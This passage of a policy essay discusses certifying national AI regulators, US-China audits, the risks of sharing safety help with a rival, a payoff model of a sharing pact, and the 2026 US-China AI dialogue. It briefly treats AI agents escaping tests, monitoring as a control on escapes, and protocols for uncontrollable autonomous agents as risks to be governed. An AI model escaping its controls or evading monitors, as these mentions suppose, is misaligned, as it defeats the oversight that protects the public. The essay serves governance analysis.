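Trager and colleagues' proposal excludes military AI, just as the Chicago Convention excludes military aircraft. Inspectors can tell a bomber from an airliner, but the same AI model can answer customers' emails and plan cyberattacks. If calling a project military exempted it from inspection, developers and governments would have a strong reason to keep their most dangerous projects secret by calling them military. Trager and colleagues also acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear energy.

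### What might make certification work anyway

The United States and China could start without a world organisation, by visiting each other's regulators on equal terms. The visitors would need only a sample of files. Suppose a regulator carried out 100 inspections last year and did 20 of them badly. Ten files chosen at random would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the bad inspections, though the visitors would still have to recognise it. The host could black out technical details that don't bear on the quality of the inspection. Each side would have a reason to keep its demands reasonable, since the other could ask for the same things next time. At present, however, the United States has few, if any, regulators with files on inspections of AI developers for a Chinese team to review.

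A narrow scope would also help. The two sides could leave out bias, censorship and privacy, on which they will never agree, and audit only how each government ensures that developers can contain and stop their own systems. Even a state unworried about misalignment has some reason to want that. Trager and colleagues point out that some standards require little knowledge of the newest methods. When a standard does require such knowledge, a state could recommend it without explaining the technical reason, much as governments give the IAEA intelligence without revealing their sources. Rivals would have trouble agreeing on such a rule, because each would suspect that the other had designed it to slow them down.

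Other countries could press even a great power to get its regulators certified by selling only to countries that have done so. The EU controls a large market, Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines essential to producing them. But these states may not want to apply that pressure. After talks in Beijing, the Dutch foreign minister said that export controls were his own country's decision and opposed an American bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment for China, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Middle powers also couldn't easily withhold chips from the United States, whose companies design most of them.

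Existing chip restrictions could even weaken the incentive. Bessent said in November that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trager and colleagues expect a certificate to be necessary for buying chips but not sufficient. If Beijing expects the same restrictions whether or not it passes an audit, it has very little reason to seek the certificate. Washington would have to promise more chips in return for better oversight, and so give up some of the lead that the restrictions are meant to protect.

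### Helping a rival to be careful

If an audit shows that a regulator is incompetent, the obvious response is to help it. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff, while France, Britain and Singapore hosted donated courses. ICAO later declared its serious concern about the country resolved. The countries that helped gave up almost nothing, because a more competent Kyrgyz aviation authority was no threat to them.

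Between rivals in AI, help can cost the giver part of its lead. It can also fail to make the world safer. Suppose a developer runs 100 risky experiments a year, each with a 0.1% chance of a serious escape, so that it should expect 0.1 escapes a year. A rival gives it better monitoring, which cuts the chance per experiment by 60%. If the developer feels safer and triples its experiments, it should now expect

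300 × 0.0004 = 0.12 escapes a year.

With this improvement in monitoring, the help does more harm than good if the developer increases its experiments by more than two and a half times. In Gan's model of the race, developers likewise offset part of any safety improvement by going faster.

The danger depends on what the rival learns. An account of how agents escaped a test, or a rule that staff must stop a run within 30 minutes of an unexplained alert, will hardly improve anyone's models. A training method that makes models follow instructions more reliably is safety research, but it also improves the product. Good monitors fall in between, because a company that trusts its monitors can leave more agents working unattended.

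In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager (2022) propose that the leader in a race share its discoveries with the laggard if the laggard holds back. Similarly, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that give up nuclear weapons gain access to peaceful nuclear technology.

A simple example, which is not their model, suggests why such a pact could survive even if the two sides disagree about the risk. As before, winning is worth 0.5 and a catastrophe is worth -1. In a race without a catastrophe, the leader would win 80% of the time. The leader thinks a race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and developing alone carries a 5% risk. The laggard puts these risks at 2% and 0.5%.

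| | Leader's expected payoff | Laggard's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| They race | 0.12 | 0.078 |
| The laggard holds back and gets nothing | 0.425 | −0.005 |
| The laggard holds back and gets a fifth of the prize | 0.33 | 0.095 |

The laggard sees little danger in racing, so it won't hold back without something in return. It would hold back for a fifth of the prize, and the leader would still be much better off than in a race. Any share for the laggard between about 17% and 64% would suit them both. They don't have to agree about the risk, because the leader's fear makes it willing to share the prize, and the laggard's optimism only increases the share it requires.

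The pact's weak point is that shared knowledge can't be taken back. If what the laggard learns would raise its chance of winning a race from 20% to 40%, breaking the pact would be worth 0.176 to it, almost twice what the pact offers. To limit this risk, the leader could share the products of its discoveries, such as medicines or access to a finished model, but not the methods. It could also share in instalments and stop if the laggard started racing. Either way, someone would have to check that the laggard was holding back, which means verifying intent.

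Nuclear history partly supports this worry. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In *Atomic Assistance*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argues that civilian nuclear aid has generally made weapons more likely to spread, though other scholars dispute this. Permissive action links, the warhead locks that the United States told the Soviet Union about, are a better model for AI safety because they don't help anyone build more warheads.

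### Where the US–China dialogue stands

The only official channel for such exchanges between the two leading AI powers is very new. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The Super Intelligence Dialogue that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on at their Washington summit, which ended the next day, was due to meet by November, as Berkowitz reported. China's foreign ministry gave a similar account, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

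The agenda could include misalignment. Bessent mentioned protocols for handling uncontrollable autonomous agents, along with the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. On 10 November he said the dialogue was also meant to prevent misunderstandings, but warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

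Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, and counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, and neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Reports of the summit describe the presidents' conversation but no working session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the round due in November took place.

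Frudd reports that Trump also said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. But Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation", which would presumably include an IAIO, while China wants any global system to run through the UN. For now, an arrangement between the two governments seems more likely than an IAIO or a UN-run system.

The dialogue so far has no agreed standards, no auditors and no penalties. Even for the planned incident-warning channel, public statements don't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two governments also have to decide what counts as a serious incident. If only damage outside the company counts, the attack on Hugging Face would have qualified, but the alert at OpenAI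 two weeks earlier would not. A lower threshold would give earlier warning, but each government would have to tell its rival about failures that had not yet hurt anyone, which officials on both sides will be reluctant to do.
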